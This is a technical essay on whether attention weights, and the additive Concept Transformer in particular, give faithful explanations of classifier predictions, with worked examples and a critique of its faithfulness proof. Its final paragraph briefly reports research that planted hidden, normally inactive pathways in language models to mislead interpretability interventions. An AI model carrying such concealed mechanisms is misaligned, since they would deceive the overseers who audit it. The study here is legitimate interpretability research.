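# Are attention-based explanations faithful when a classifier is built to add up concept contributions?

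## Attention in classifiers and what a faithful explanation is

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. It might sort photographs by bird species, or film reviews into positive and negative. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which contain many numbers set by training, and nobody can read the reason for a prediction directly from those numbers. Many networks have a component called attention, which gives every part of the input a weight, and researchers have often shown users these weights as an explanation. Since 2019, researchers have disputed whether the weights should be used this way. Some designers have responded by changing the classifier itself, so that each class's score is a sum of contributions from named concepts, such as "black wing", and attention sets the size of each contribution. The Concept Transformer is a classifier component of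 this kind, and its designers claim that its attention weights explain its predictions faithfully. Judging that claim requires a definition of "faithful" and an account of what goes wrong in ordinary networks.

### Class scores, attention and concepts

A classifier computes a score, or logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three bird species become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Explanations often concern the scores because a score can be a sum of parts, while each probability depends on all the scores.

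Before any of this, an encoder turns the raw input into features, commonly one vector (a list of numbers) for each word of a text or each small patch of an image. Attention then combines these vectors. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, lay out the arithmetic for a small text classifier. From each word t the network computes a key vector k_t and a value vector v_t. It computes a query vector q from a marker that the designers add to the text to collect information for the classification. The dot product of query and key is a single number, larger the better the two match, and softmax turns these numbers into attention weights:

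α_t = exp(q·k_t / √d) / Σ_u exp(q·k_u / √d)

Here d is the dimension of the key vectors. The weights are positive and sum to one. Attention outputs the weighted sum of the values, Σ_t α_t v_t. A unit that performs this computation is called a head, and networks usually run several heads in parallel. In the classifier of Lopardo and colleagues, a linear layer reduces each head's output to one number, and the score is the average of those numbers. The classifier labels a review positive if the score is above zero.

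Attention can also weigh concepts instead of words or patches. A concept is a named property that a vector or a number represents inside the model. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, define it as a variable that takes part in producing the output, paired with a human-readable description of what the variable represents. Concept bottleneck models, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, compute concept scores from the input, then predict the class from those scores. If the last step is linear, every class score is a weighted sum of concept scores.

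### Faithful, plausible, built in or added later

An explanation is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its output, and plausible if people find it convincing. It can be one without the other. Suppose a classifier labels a film review negative and a display highlights the words "boring" and "waste". Most readers will find this plausible, but it is unfaithful if the classifier relied on the length of the review instead. A display that revealed the reliance on length would be faithful, but many readers would find it odd. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, conclude that human judgement can settle whether an explanation is plausible, but that checking whether it is faithful takes an intervention, because faithfulness is a claim about what happens when somebody changes the model's workings.

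Many explanations come from a separate method applied to a trained model. Gradient methods measure how fast a score changes when an input changes slightly. LIME and SHAP, two widely used tools, alter or remove parts of the input and record the effect. These methods work on almost any model, but they often disagree. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They trace much of the disagreement to choices that users rarely see, such as what it means for a feature to be absent. Madsen and colleagues attribute the problem mainly to standard training, which rewards good predictions but does not make the model's response to a missing word meaningful or align its internal variables with human ideas.

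A built-in explanation is part of the model's own computation. In a linear model, the simplest case, each coefficient times its input is exactly what that input adds to the output. Attention weights only partly fit this definition. The network computes and uses them, but it is a person who later interprets them as measures of importance. Kadem and Zheng therefore class attention maps with the explanations that people compute after training.

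### The dispute of 2019

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested attention weights in text models. Their main model encoded each text with a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that processes text in both directions, so the vector at each word can carry information from every other word. They trained it on tasks that included film reviews, news articles, hospital discharge notes and question answering. They reasoned that if attention explained predictions faithfully, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should produce different predictions.

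They compared the attention weights with two other measures of each word's importance, the gradient of the output with respect to the word and the change in the output after deleting it. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and near 0 for unrelated ones. Across tasks and classes, mean agreement ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 for gradients and from 0.05 to 0.44 for deletion. When they replaced the LSTM with a simple encoder that processes each word on its own, agreement with gradients rose to between 0.48 and 0.84. On the IMDB film reviews, it rose from 0.37 to about 0.65. They suspected that agreement was lower with the LSTM because it mixes information across words. Each attention weight belongs to a vector that may hold information from the whole text, but it is displayed as the weight of one word.

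To test whether different attention weights change the prediction, Jain and Wallace kept the trained encoder and final layer and replaced only the weights. They shuffled the weights among the words 100 times per text and took the median change in the output. They also searched for weights as far as possible from the originals that changed the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). They measured distance by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which ranges from 0 to about 0.69, and the search often came close to that maximum. In one negative film review, the model's output was 0.01 and the word "waste" had a high weight. The search moved the weight to other words, chiefly "was", and the output stayed at 0.01. Shuffling changed it by a median of 0.006. Someone reading the new weights would attribute the prediction to "was", but "was" and "waste" cannot both be responsible for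 it. The hospital notes on diabetes were an exception, because changing the weights did change the prediction for patients who had the disease, probably because a few indicative words determined it.

Jain and Wallace listed weak points in their tests. Gradients and deletions are not ground truth, unimportant words may add noise to Kendall's τ, and the attention component might be unlikely to produce the weights that the search found.

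Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the agreement results convincing but disputed the experiment that replaced the attention weights. They argued that training adjusts the attention component together with the encoder and the final layer, so freely reassigning the weights does not
 give a model that training could have produced. They also argued that the search for replacement weights had too much freedom because it ran separately on each review. An average IMDB review has 179 words, which a binary classifier reduces to one number, so such a search will easily find other weights that give the same number. Finally, they argued that an explanation does not have to be unique, so finding another one does not make the one attention offers false.

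They then ran four tests. In one, they froze the attention weights to be equal for all words and trained the rest of the network. Performance hardly changed on two news tasks, so they set those aside, because a task that does not need attention cannot be used to test whether attention explains anything. In another, they trained eight models from different random starting points to measure how much the weights vary from that alone. The weights were stable on SST, a set of short film-review sentences, but varied widely on notes of patients without diabetes, which makes Jain and Wallace's alternative weights for those notes less striking.

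A third test gave ready-made weights to a simpler network that processes each word separately and has to use those weights. For the fourth, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a full adversarial model, a second LSTM that copies the first one's predictions while keeping its attention weights as different as possible from the first one's. The table gives F1 scores, which measure accuracy on the positive class, with 1 being perfect.

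| Task | LSTM, learned weights | LSTM, equal weights | Simple network, equal weights | Simple network, own weights | Simple network, LSTM's weights | Simple network, adversary's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.699 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.920 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.817 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.888 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

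On all four tasks, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained an adversary whose attention weights differed from the original model's by more than 0.4 on average, with an F1 score about as good. The IMDB adversary had an F1 score of 0.906, and its outputs differed from the original's by 0.014 on average. For the same change in output, though, the trained adversaries could not move the weights nearly as far as the text-by-text search had.

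The simple network did better with the LSTM's weights than with weights it learned for itself, and on three tasks it did much worse with the adversary's. Wiegreffe and Pinter took this as evidence that trained attention captures something real about which words matter. This is a weaker claim than faithfulness. An adversary's encoder may move the information in "brilliant" into a neighbouring word's vector and place the weight there. Those weights would describe the adversary correctly but be useless to a network that handles each word alone. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that attention could still serve as a plausible explanation, but that the adversaries should concern anyone who wants the one faithful account of a prediction.

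### Where the dispute stands

The debate is unresolved. Lopardo and colleagues (2024) saw no definitive theoretical support for either position, and Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, still describe the question as contested. Even so, most studies of multimodal attention models that use a model-specific explanation still rely on the attention weights, according to the review *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (2025).

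Recent experiments mostly find that attention weights provide some information about importance, but less than other methods do. In *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025) masked the top-ranked words of a text and measured how far the model's output for its predicted class fell. On IMDB reviews, the average fall was 0.039 for a random ranking, 0.133 for raw attention from the classification marker, 0.178 for SHAP, and 0.236 for attention multiplied by its gradient, which adds information about how the output responds to each weight.

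Some results favour attention more strongly. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) ranked image patches by attention rollout, which multiplies the attention matrices of all layers together. This ranking scored 0.221 on a deletion test where lower is better. Grad-CAM, a gradient method, scored 0.492 on the same network, no better than a random ranking (0.480). In *CVTA* (2026), a model for irregular time series, masking the three most attended variables raised the squared prediction error by 0.0417, while masking the least attended ones barely changed it. The CVTA test sets weights to zero in a trained model without retraining it, so Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection applies to it too.

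Dangal and Shakya did the opposite, raising attention to articles, prepositions and punctuation in small language models by 16–24%. They saw no effect in two of the models, signs of harm in a third and a mixed effect near zero in the fourth. The study is small, with only two random seeds for some models, and they confirmed the rise in attention only at short distances, while the null results concern longer ones. Summarizing the debate, Kadem and Zheng call attention a "partial but valuable explanatory signal" when interventions back it up. On this evidence, each model has to be tested separately to determine whether attention explains its predictions.

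### Why ordinary attention weights can mislead

An attention weight is only one factor in what an item adds to the output. The item's value vector is the other, and it can be long or short and can point with or against the rest. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, express the share of item j in the attention output o as a product:

share of j = α_j × (‖v_j‖ / ‖o‖) × cos(o, v_j)

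The shares sum to one, and unlike attention weights they can be negative. When the two researchers removed tokens (words or pieces of words) from the computations of four language models, raw attention was the worst of four guides to which tokens mattered, and the full product was the best. A token's attention weight can differ greatly from its contribution. Many models put a great deal of attention on an "attention sink", often the first token, whatever it is. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) reports that in five models the sink's value vector was 3 to 10 times shorter than a typical one. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) reports that in several models that process images and text, sinks received 29–77% of the attention within the image but supplied 3–16% of the size of the output. In another model, Gemma-4, the same attention pattern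 did affect the output, so the weights alone do not show whether a sink matters to the output.

Nonlinear layers usually follow attention. Suppose two words each add 0.6 to a sum, and the next layer passes on only the part above 1. The output is 0.2, and removing either word reduces it to zero. Each word is therefore responsible for the whole output, and no way of dividing it between them is simply correct. The attention weights, 0.5 and 0.5, do not reflect this. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, such layers follow every round of attention.

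Another problem is that the encoder has usually mixed the items before the weighted sum, so the vector at the position of "waste" may hold information from "what a waste of time" or from the whole review. Agreement rose when Jain and Wallace used an encoder that keeps words apart, which suggests that this mixing accounts for much of the mismatch in their LSTM.

An additive head deals with the first two problems. It is a final layer that computes each class score as a sum of separate contributions. Each contribution includes both the weight and what the weight multiplies, and no nonlinear layer comes between the contributions and the class score. However, the encoder still mixes information from its inputs before the head receives it.

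### Five conditions for a built-in explanation

In August 2026, Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs published a definition of inherent interpretability that sets five conditions for a faithful built-in explanation. They wrote it for language models such as their own Steerling-8B, but it fits any model with an attribution, a rule that credits parts of an output to particular variables. Whether a model meets the definition depends on the user's choice of attribution, interventions of interest, human descriptions of the variables, error tolerance ξ and minimum share ζ of the prediction. The examples here concern a bird classifier.

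| Condition | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nativeness | The variables in the explanation are part of the computation that produces the output. | The network computes the class score from its "black wing" number; a detector that somebody trains afterwards on the network's features would not qualify. |
| Agreement | The explanation predicts the effect of an intervention to within ξ, before anyone carries it out. | The explanation credits "black wing" with 1.5 points, and setting that concept to zero lowers the class score by 1.5. |
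| Validity | Training has prepared the model for the interventions. | A tester changes "black wing" only to values that occurred in training. |
| Interpretation | The human description of each variable is accurate. | The "black wing" number responds to black wings and does not also track the water behind the bird. |
| Coverage | The variables account for at least a share ζ of the prediction, and the explanation reports the rest. | Named concepts supply 9 of the 10 points in a class score, and the explanation lists the remaining point as unexplained. |

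Nativeness, agreement and validity make up what Madsen and colleagues call causal faithfulness, which means that the explanation is right about what the variable does. Interpretation and coverage make up semantic faithfulness, which concerns human understanding. A model can have causal faithfulness without semantic faithfulness. In their example, a variable labeled "sports" also encodes gender. The attribution still correctly predicts what happens when someone changes the variable, but the label describes only part of what the variable encodes.

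By their account, an additive concept bottleneck ensures nativeness and exact agreement (ξ = 0). The other three conditions depend on the training method and data. The definition also doesn't cover parts of the network outside the chosen attribution, so an account of how concept scores add up to a class score can be exact even if nobody understands the underlying encoder.

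## How the Concept Transformer turns attention into a sum of contributions

The Concept Transformer is an additive head that replaces the last step of a classifier. Rigotti, Miksovic and colleagues at IBM Research in Zurich presented it in *Attention-based Interpretability with Concept Transformers* (2022), and designed it to fit on top of any encoder and train together with that encoder. They responded to the dispute over attention in text models by letting no further layers process what attention has combined. They took the idea of a plain sum from earlier work, including the self-explaining networks of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018).

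### Queries from the image, keys and values from the concepts

The encoder divides a photograph of a bird into P patches and outputs a feature vector for each. The Concept Transformer multiplies each feature vector by a learned matrix to get a query q_p. It also stores C vectors, one for each concept. These start as small random numbers, and training adjusts them along with the rest of the network. Two more learned matrices turn each concept vector into a key k_c and a value v_c.

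In the Concept Transformer, the input supplies only the queries, and the keys and values are constant once training ends. In the small text classifier of Lopardo and colleagues, the keys and values came from the words of the review, so they changed with every review.

The attention weight that patch p gives to concept c is

α_pc = exp(q_p·k_c / √d) / Σ_c′ exp(q_p·k_c′ / √d)

where d is again the dimension of the keys. The sum in the denominator runs over the concepts, so each patch divides a total weight of one among them. If each concept's weights summed to one across the patches instead, averaging over patches would give every concept a score of 1/P for every image, and the scores would carry no information.

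An attention weight is therefore a concept's share of a patch's total weight, and it does not directly measure whether the concept is present. Even for a patch of empty sky, the whole weight is divided among the bird concepts, and when a patch shows many concepts at once, each can receive only a little.

### From attention to class scores

Each patch now has an output vector Σ_c α_pc v_c, a mixture of the concept values. An output matrix O turns this vector into one number per class, and the module averages these numbers over the patches. Write o_i for the column of O that belongs to class i. The score of class i is then

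s_i = (1/P) Σ_p Σ_c α_pc (v_c·o_i)

The product v_c·o_i is the same for every patch, so it can move outside the sum over patches:

s_i = Σ_c [(1/P) Σ_p α_pc] (v_c·o_i) = Σ_c γ_c(x) (β_c)_i

The bracketed term is the relevance score γ_c(x), the average attention from image x to concept c. The number v_c·o_i is the entry for class i in the concept weight β_c. Their product is concept c's contribution to the score for class i.

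The rearrangement works only because the output matrix and the averaging are both linear.

The concept weights are the same for every image because the concept values and the output matrix are fixed after training. For 108 bird concepts and 200 species, the weights form a table of 21,600 entries. Only the relevance scores change from image to image. If "black wing" has a relevance score of 0.2 in one image and 0.4 in another, its contribution to every species is twice as large in the second image. The other relevance scores must then be lower by 0.2 in total, because the scores sum to one.

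Rigotti and colleagues describe the result as a multinomial logistic regression, the standard linear classifier for several classes, whose inputs are the positive numbers γ_c(x). The encoder and the attention softmax are nonlinear, but they come before the sum. Only the final softmax comes after it, and it preserves the order of the classes. Rigotti and colleagues also use this form to derive a proposition about how setting a relevance score to zero affects a class's probability.

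They describe the contributions as adding up to log-probabilities, which needs a small correction. The contributions add up to the class score, and a class's log-probability is its score minus a term that depends on all the scores. That term is the same for every class, so it cancels when one compares two classes:

log(P_i / P_j) = Σ_c γ_c(x) [(β_c)_i − (β_c)_j]

The additive explanation is therefore exact for the class scores and for the odds between any two classes, but not for a single probability.

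### An example with three concepts

Suppose an image has two patches and the classifier has three concepts. The concepts' attention weights are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 for the first patch and 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1 for the second. Each concept's relevance score is its average attention weight across the two patches, so the scores are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The table shows these scores multiplied by the concept weights for three classes, A, B and C.

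| | Relevance score | Concept weight (A, B, C) | Contribution to A | Contribution to B | Contribution to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept 1 | 0.6 | (2, 0, −1) | 1.2 | 0 | −0.6 |
| Concept 2 | 0.3 | (1, 3, 0) | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Concept 3 | 0.1 | (0, 1, 4) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Class score | | | 1.5 | 1.0 | −0.2 |
| Probability | | | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.10 |

Concept 1 has the most attention. It adds 1.2 to class A, adds nothing to class B and subtracts 0.6 from class C. Attention is never negative, so a display of attention alone would show that concept 1 is important but not that it counts against class C. Attention is also a poor guide to the relative size of contributions. Concept 3 has one sixth of concept 1's attention, but its effect on class C is two thirds as large.

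Subtracting each concept's contribution to B from its contribution to A shows why the classifier chose A over B. Concept 1 favours A by 1.2, concept 2 favours B by 0.6, and concept 3 favours B by 0.1. The total is 0.5 in favour of A, which makes A about 1.65 times as probable as B. Only the concept weights show that two of the three concepts favoured B.

### Several attention heads and two kinds of concept

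The formula above describes a single attention head, but Rigotti and colleagues used several in their experiments. Each head has its own attention weights and its own part of the value vectors, so each concept has a separate relevance score and concept weight in every head. The class score is still an exact sum, now over both heads and concepts.

The code that Rigotti and colleagues print with the paper averages the attention over heads before returning it, which can hide how much a concept contributed. Suppose a concept's weight for class A is 2 in one head and −2 in another. For one image, the concept gets attention of 0.9 in the first head and 0.1 in the second, so it contributes 1.8 − 0.2 = 1.6. For another image, it gets 0.1 and 0.9, so it contributes −1.6. The averaged attention is 0.5 in both cases. To recover the contributions, a user has to keep the attention values for each head.

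The bird classifier also uses both part-level concepts, such as a black eye or a yellow forehead, which belong to a place in the image, and whole-image concepts, such as the bird's general shape or main colour. Rigotti and colleagues give each kind its own Concept Transformer. The part-level module receives the patch features, while the whole-image module receives a single vector that summarises the photograph, as if the image had one patch.

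Each module produces a score for every class, and combining the two sets of scores linearly keeps the calculation additive. The paper describes averaging the two sets, but its code adds them. The sums are twice as large as the averages, which makes the probabilities more extreme but leaves the order of the classes unchanged.

The attention weights in each module sum to one, so the weight on a wing colour does not affect the weight on a body shape. The 108 bird concepts are usually divided into 95 part-level concepts and 13 whole-image ones. If attention were spread evenly within each module, a part-level concept would have a weight of about 0.01 and a whole-image concept about 0.08. Ranking all the concepts in one list by attention would therefore put most whole-image concepts near the top simply because their module has fewer concepts.

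Later designs have kept this layout. *ASCENT-ViT* (Sinha, Xiong and Zhang, 2025) changes the features that go into the attention step, combining information from several image scales so that the concepts depend less on how large an object appears. Its final step still multiplies attention by concept values, projects the result linearly onto the classes and adds the part-level and whole-image scores.

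### The explanation loss

Nothing in the sum makes the seventeenth concept vector stand for black wings. If the network trains on class labels alone, it can use its concept vectors for anything that helps to separate the classes. Rigotti and colleagues attach the names with a second training penalty, the explanation loss:

L = L_cls + λ ‖A − H‖²

L_cls is the ordinary penalty for wrong classifications. A is the table of attention weights, with one row per patch and one column per concept, and H is a table of the same shape with the weights people want. The bird dataset records where the parts of each bird are, so the designers know which patches should attend to wing concepts. The squared norm is the sum of the squared differences between matching entries in the two tables.

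The whole-image case has one row of attention weights. If the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the annotation lists only concept 1, the target is (1, 0, 0) and the penalty is 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.26. If the annotation lists only concept 2, the penalty is 0.36 + 0.49 + 0.01 = 0.86. When several concepts are present, the target has to divide the weight among them, because attention weights cannot sum to more than one.

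The multiplier λ sets how much this penalty counts relative to classification errors. At λ = 0 the annotations have no effect. With λ = 2, the two penalties in the example would add 0.52 and 1.72 to the loss. On a third dataset of everyday objects, raising λ brought the attention weights closer to the annotations and hardly changed accuracy. The annotations are used only during training, and the trained classifier receives only a photograph.

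Rigotti and colleagues call the explanations "faithful by design" and "plausible by construction". The explanations are faithful in the sense that the sum is exact for any values of the learned numbers, including the random ones before training. Their plausibility depends on how far training has reduced the explanation loss, and on whether the attention weights also match human judgement on new images. The explanation loss sets no target for the concept weights. These are trained to get the classes right, so "black wing" might have a high weight for a species without black wings if that improved accuracy.

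### Odd and even digits

Rigotti and colleagues first demonstrated the module on MNIST, a dataset of small images of handwritten digits. The classifier had to decide whether each digit was odd or even, and the ten concepts were the digits themselves. A good explanation for a 7 would be that it is odd because it is a 7. All the concepts applied to the whole image, so there was effectively one patch, and the relevance scores were its attention weights.

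They trained the classifier on between 100 and 7,000 images, once with the annotations (λ = 2) and once without them (λ = 0). With 7,000 images, both versions reached 99% accuracy. With 100 to 500 images, the annotations improved accuracy by around 5%. It is unsurprising that the annotations help when the training set is small, because they contain more information than the labels. For example, an annotation that identifies a 7 also rules out the other odd digits.

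The version trained without annotations reaches 99% accuracy. It has the same architecture and computes its class scores by the same exact sum, but nothing has tied its ten concept vectors to the ten digits. High accuracy and an additive head therefore do not ensure that the concepts have the meanings people assign to them.

In one of the published errors, the classifier labelled an 8 as odd. Its attention went mostly to the concept "9", with a smaller share to "8". Rigotti and colleagues attributed the error to confusion with a 9, and noted that the handwritten digit looks rather like one. Attention to "9" raises the score for odd, and attention to "8" raises the score for even. The additive form therefore supports their explanation only if the two concepts have about equally strong weights, so that the larger share of attention determines the label. The weights probably are similar, because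 each digit alone determines whether the answer is odd or even.

In *Concept-Centric Transformers*, Hong and Pavlic (2023) tried a harder task of the same kind, using CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes that form 20 larger groups. The group "people", for example, contains babies, boys, girls, men and women. Hong and Pavlic used the classes as concepts and had the model predict the group. The Concept Transformer predicted the right group for 92.1% of images, but gave the most attention to the right concept for only 73.3%. So for at least 18.8% of images, it predicted the right group while attending most to a wrong concept.

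The classifier correctly put a photograph of a boy in the group "people", but it attended most to the concept "baby". For a photograph of a shark, it attended most to "ray". The sum is still exact in both cases. "Baby" and "boy" can both have a high concept weight for "people", so confusing them does not lower the classifier's accuracy. The explanation shows the user which concept vector supported the answer, but it describes the photograph incorrectly.

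### Bird species

The main test used CUB-200-2011, a dataset of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Each photograph is labelled with which of 312 visual attributes it shows, such as beak shape and back colour. Rigotti and colleagues kept an attribute for a species only if at least 45% of that species' photographs showed it, and then dropped attributes that remained in fewer than nine species. This left 108 concepts. The encoder was a vision transformer, which mixes information between patches before the Concept Transformer receives them.

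Their 2022 results table gives an accuracy of 88.0% with concept annotations and 76.9% without, a gain of 11.1 percentage points, or about 14% in relative terms. The paper's text gives the gain as 8.2%, and its introduction gives 8–9%. Neither figure matches the table on either measure. The table is probably right, because Hong and Pavlic reran the Concept Transformer and got 86.4% with annotations and 75.4% without, a difference of 11 points.

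Both versions in this comparison have the additive head, so the gain measures the value of the annotations but does not show whether the additive head reduces accuracy. Testing that would require a comparison with the same encoder and an ordinary final layer, which the 2022 table does not include. Rigotti and colleagues instead compared their result with those of older networks, including 85.1% for B-CNN, which has no built-in explanation, and 84.8% for ProtoPNet, which explains its predictions by similarity to parts of training images.

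Hong and Pavlic did make the direct comparison, on 200 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs with no concept annotations. A small vision transformer reached 83.3% accuracy with an ordinary final layer and 27.0% with a Concept Transformer as its final layer. They reused a learning rate from the bird experiments, so better tuning might close part of the gap. Still, the module seems to depend heavily on annotations when a task has many classes.

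Their own variant, which computes the concept vectors from the images instead of storing them, reached 83.7% on the same task. The class scores are still sums of attention times concept weight, but the concept weights vary with the images, so no single table of weights applies to every photograph. The fixed table makes the original design easy to inspect, but these results suggest that it also limits what the classifier can learn without annotations.

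Accuracy on the bird dataset has risen since 2022. Hong and Pavlic's variant reached 91.2% with a large encoder, and *Concept-wise Attention for Fine-grained Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports 89.13% for another classifier that applies attention to concepts.

A recent audit gives reason for caution about all of these numbers. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on only the attributes that annotators had marked for each photograph. The best classifier identified 37.5% of the birds correctly. They do not treat this as a strict limit, because a single annotator marked each photograph and made mistakes, and because a network can detect subtle differences that a yes-or-no label leaves out. They also audited other concept models, not the Concept Transformer. But 88.0% is so far above 37.5% that the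 relevance scores very likely carry information about the species beyond the presence or absence of the named attributes.

Rigotti and colleagues also used the attention weights to diagnose why the classifier labelled a scarlet tanager, a red bird with black wings, as a summer tanager. Their first reason was that the photograph did not fully show the black upper parts and black main colour that had helped the classifier recognise another scarlet tanager. Their second was that "perching-like shape", which they describe as typical of the summer tanager, had replaced "black wing" among the most attended concepts.

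The first reason fits the additive form well. If "black wing" receives almost no attention, it can add almost nothing to the score for the scarlet tanager, whatever its concept weight. The second is harder to assess from attention alone. Both tanagers perch, so attention to the shape concept favours the summer tanager only if the concept has a higher weight for that species than for the scarlet tanager. Subtracting one species' contributions from the other's, as in the three-concept example, would show how much each concept added to the error, and the trained model contains the numbers needed to do this.

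Hong and Pavlic found a similar pattern in another pair of species. The Concept Transformer labelled several photographs of Brandt's cormorants as pelagic cormorants, and the attributes with the most attention included some that usually accompany correct identifications of the pelagic cormorant. There are two possible explanations, and the sum of contributions would be exact under both. The network may have misidentified the attributes and therefore the species, or the encoder may have misidentified the species first, with attention then going to that species' attributes.

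## What the proof of faithfulness shows and where it stops

Rigotti and colleagues support the phrase "faithful by design" with a short mathematical result, Proposition 1. It concerns each concept's preferred class, the class for which the concept has its largest concept weight. In the three-concept example, concept 1 has weights of 2, 0 and −1 for classes A, B and C, so its preferred class is A. Rigotti and colleagues claim that setting a concept's relevance score to zero from outside must lower the probability of its preferred class, and that the score correlates positively with that probability.

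The zeroing claim is true, but it describes a change that the trained classifier never makes when it classifies a photograph. The correlation claim does not follow from the proof, and a two-concept example contradicts it. The gap also matters for Hong and Pavlic's variant, because they cite Proposition 1 as the guarantee that it is faithful.

### Why zeroing a score lowers the probability

Write *a* for concept c's preferred class and R_i for the total that all the other concepts contribute to class i. The probability of the preferred class is then

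P(a) = exp((β_c)_a γ_c + R_a) / Σ_i exp((β_c)_i γ_c + R_i)

The denominator has one term for each class. Replacing every (β_c)_i in it with (β_c)_a, the largest of them, increases the terms for all the other classes because γ_c is positive, so the fraction shrinks. The factor exp((β_c)_a γ_c) now appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels. This leaves exp(R_a) / Σ_i exp(R_i), the probability of class *a* when γ_c is zero, so the original probability was higher than this.

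In the three-concept example, setting concept 1's score to zero makes its contributions zero and leaves the other concepts' contributions unchanged. The class scores change from 1.5, 1.0 and −0.2 to 0.3, 1.0 and 0.4, and the probability of A falls from 0.56 to 0.24.

The proof does not depend on training and holds for any concept weights, including those of the digit classifier trained without annotations. It also sets no minimum on how far a class's probability falls when a concept is zeroed. Suppose a concept has a relevance score of 0.6 and weights of 0.01 and 0 for two classes whose scores are otherwise equal. Zeroing the concept lowers the probability of the first class by less than 0.002.

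The guarantee also covers only one class per concept. The bird classifier has 108 concepts and 200 species, so with a single head at least 92 species are not the preferred class of any concept, and Proposition 1 does not apply to their probabilities. Each attribute also occurs in at least nine species, so at least eight of the species that have it are not its preferred class.

For those other classes, zeroing a concept can raise the class's probability even when the concept's contribution to it is positive. A positive contribution raises a class's score, but it raises the probability only if the rival classes gain less. Concept 2 in the example contributes 0.3 to class A but 0.9 to class B, so zeroing it raises the probability of A from 0.56 to 0.63.

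### A change that softmax rules out

After zeroing, the relevance scores in the example are 0, 0.3 and 0.1, which sum to 0.4. The classifier cannot produce these scores for any image, because its relevance scores always sum to one. *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) treats the fixed total as a limitation of softmax attention in general.

Serrano and Smith (2019) met the same problem in *Is Attention Interpretable?* when they removed items from the attention layer of text classifiers. They set an item's weight to zero and then rescaled the remaining weights to sum to one. Without rescaling, the document's vector would shrink towards zero in a way that never happened in training, so the test might not reflect the model's normal behaviour.

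In the Concept Transformer, one can rescale either the relevance scores, which are averages over patches, or the attention weights within each patch before averaging. The second way is closer to what softmax would do if the concept stopped matching the image. It changes the first patch's weights from 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 to 0, 0.5 and 0.5, and the second patch's from 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1 to 0, 0.83 and 0.17.

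| Treatment of concept 1 | Relevance scores | Class scores (A, B, C) | Probabilities (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left in place | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 1.5, 1.0, −0.2 | 0.56, 0.34, 0.10 |
| Set to zero | 0, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.3, 1.0, 0.4 | 0.24, 0.49, 0.27 |
| Set to zero, averages rescaled | 0, 0.75, 0.25 | 0.75, 2.5, 1.0 | 0.12, 0.72, 0.16 |
| Set to zero, each patch rescaled | 0, 0.67, 0.33 | 0.67, 2.33, 1.33 | 0.12, 0.64, 0.24 |

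Plain zeroing leaves the probability of A twice as high as rescaling does, partly because it shrinks the total attention, which brings the class scores closer together. Zeroing all three concepts would give every class a score of zero and therefore the same probability. So the choice of how to define a feature's absence, which Sarpong and Commey blamed for many disagreements between explanation methods, matters even inside a single additive head.

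Rescaling the remaining attention after removing a concept can reverse the result. Suppose the first concept has weights (1, 0) for classes A and B, the second has weights (5, 0), and their relevance scores are 0.9 and 0.1. The probability of A is 0.80. Setting the first concept's score to zero lowers it to 0.62, as Proposition 1 requires. But if the second concept receives the removed attention, the probability of A rises to 0.99. The claim about zeroing therefore holds only when the removed attention is not redistributed to other concepts.

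The validity condition of Madsen and colleagues applies here. It requires that training has prepared a model for the interventions a tester makes. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show how easily an intervention can break this condition in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. They prove that replacing single coordinates of a network's internal state will eventually produce unnatural states, unless the natural states fill a box with sides parallel to the axes. The possible relevance scores of three concepts form a triangle, not a box, so changing one score even slightly while holding the others fixed produces a point outside the triangle.

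Grant and colleagues call such a departure harmless if the rest of the network ignores it, and pernicious if it activates pathways that the network does not use on natural inputs. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted such pathways in four language models, where they were inactive on every benchmark prompt. They then trained a search for the part of the internal state that controls whether a model continues a sentence with "he" or "she". When the planted pathways were of the more detectable kinds, they supplied more than half of the decision margin in 81–100% of the search's successes. The danger may be rare in practice, because in unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on unusual activity in individual neurons. But in an unmodified Qwen model, about 30% of the successes from one kind of search on a grammar task were suspect.

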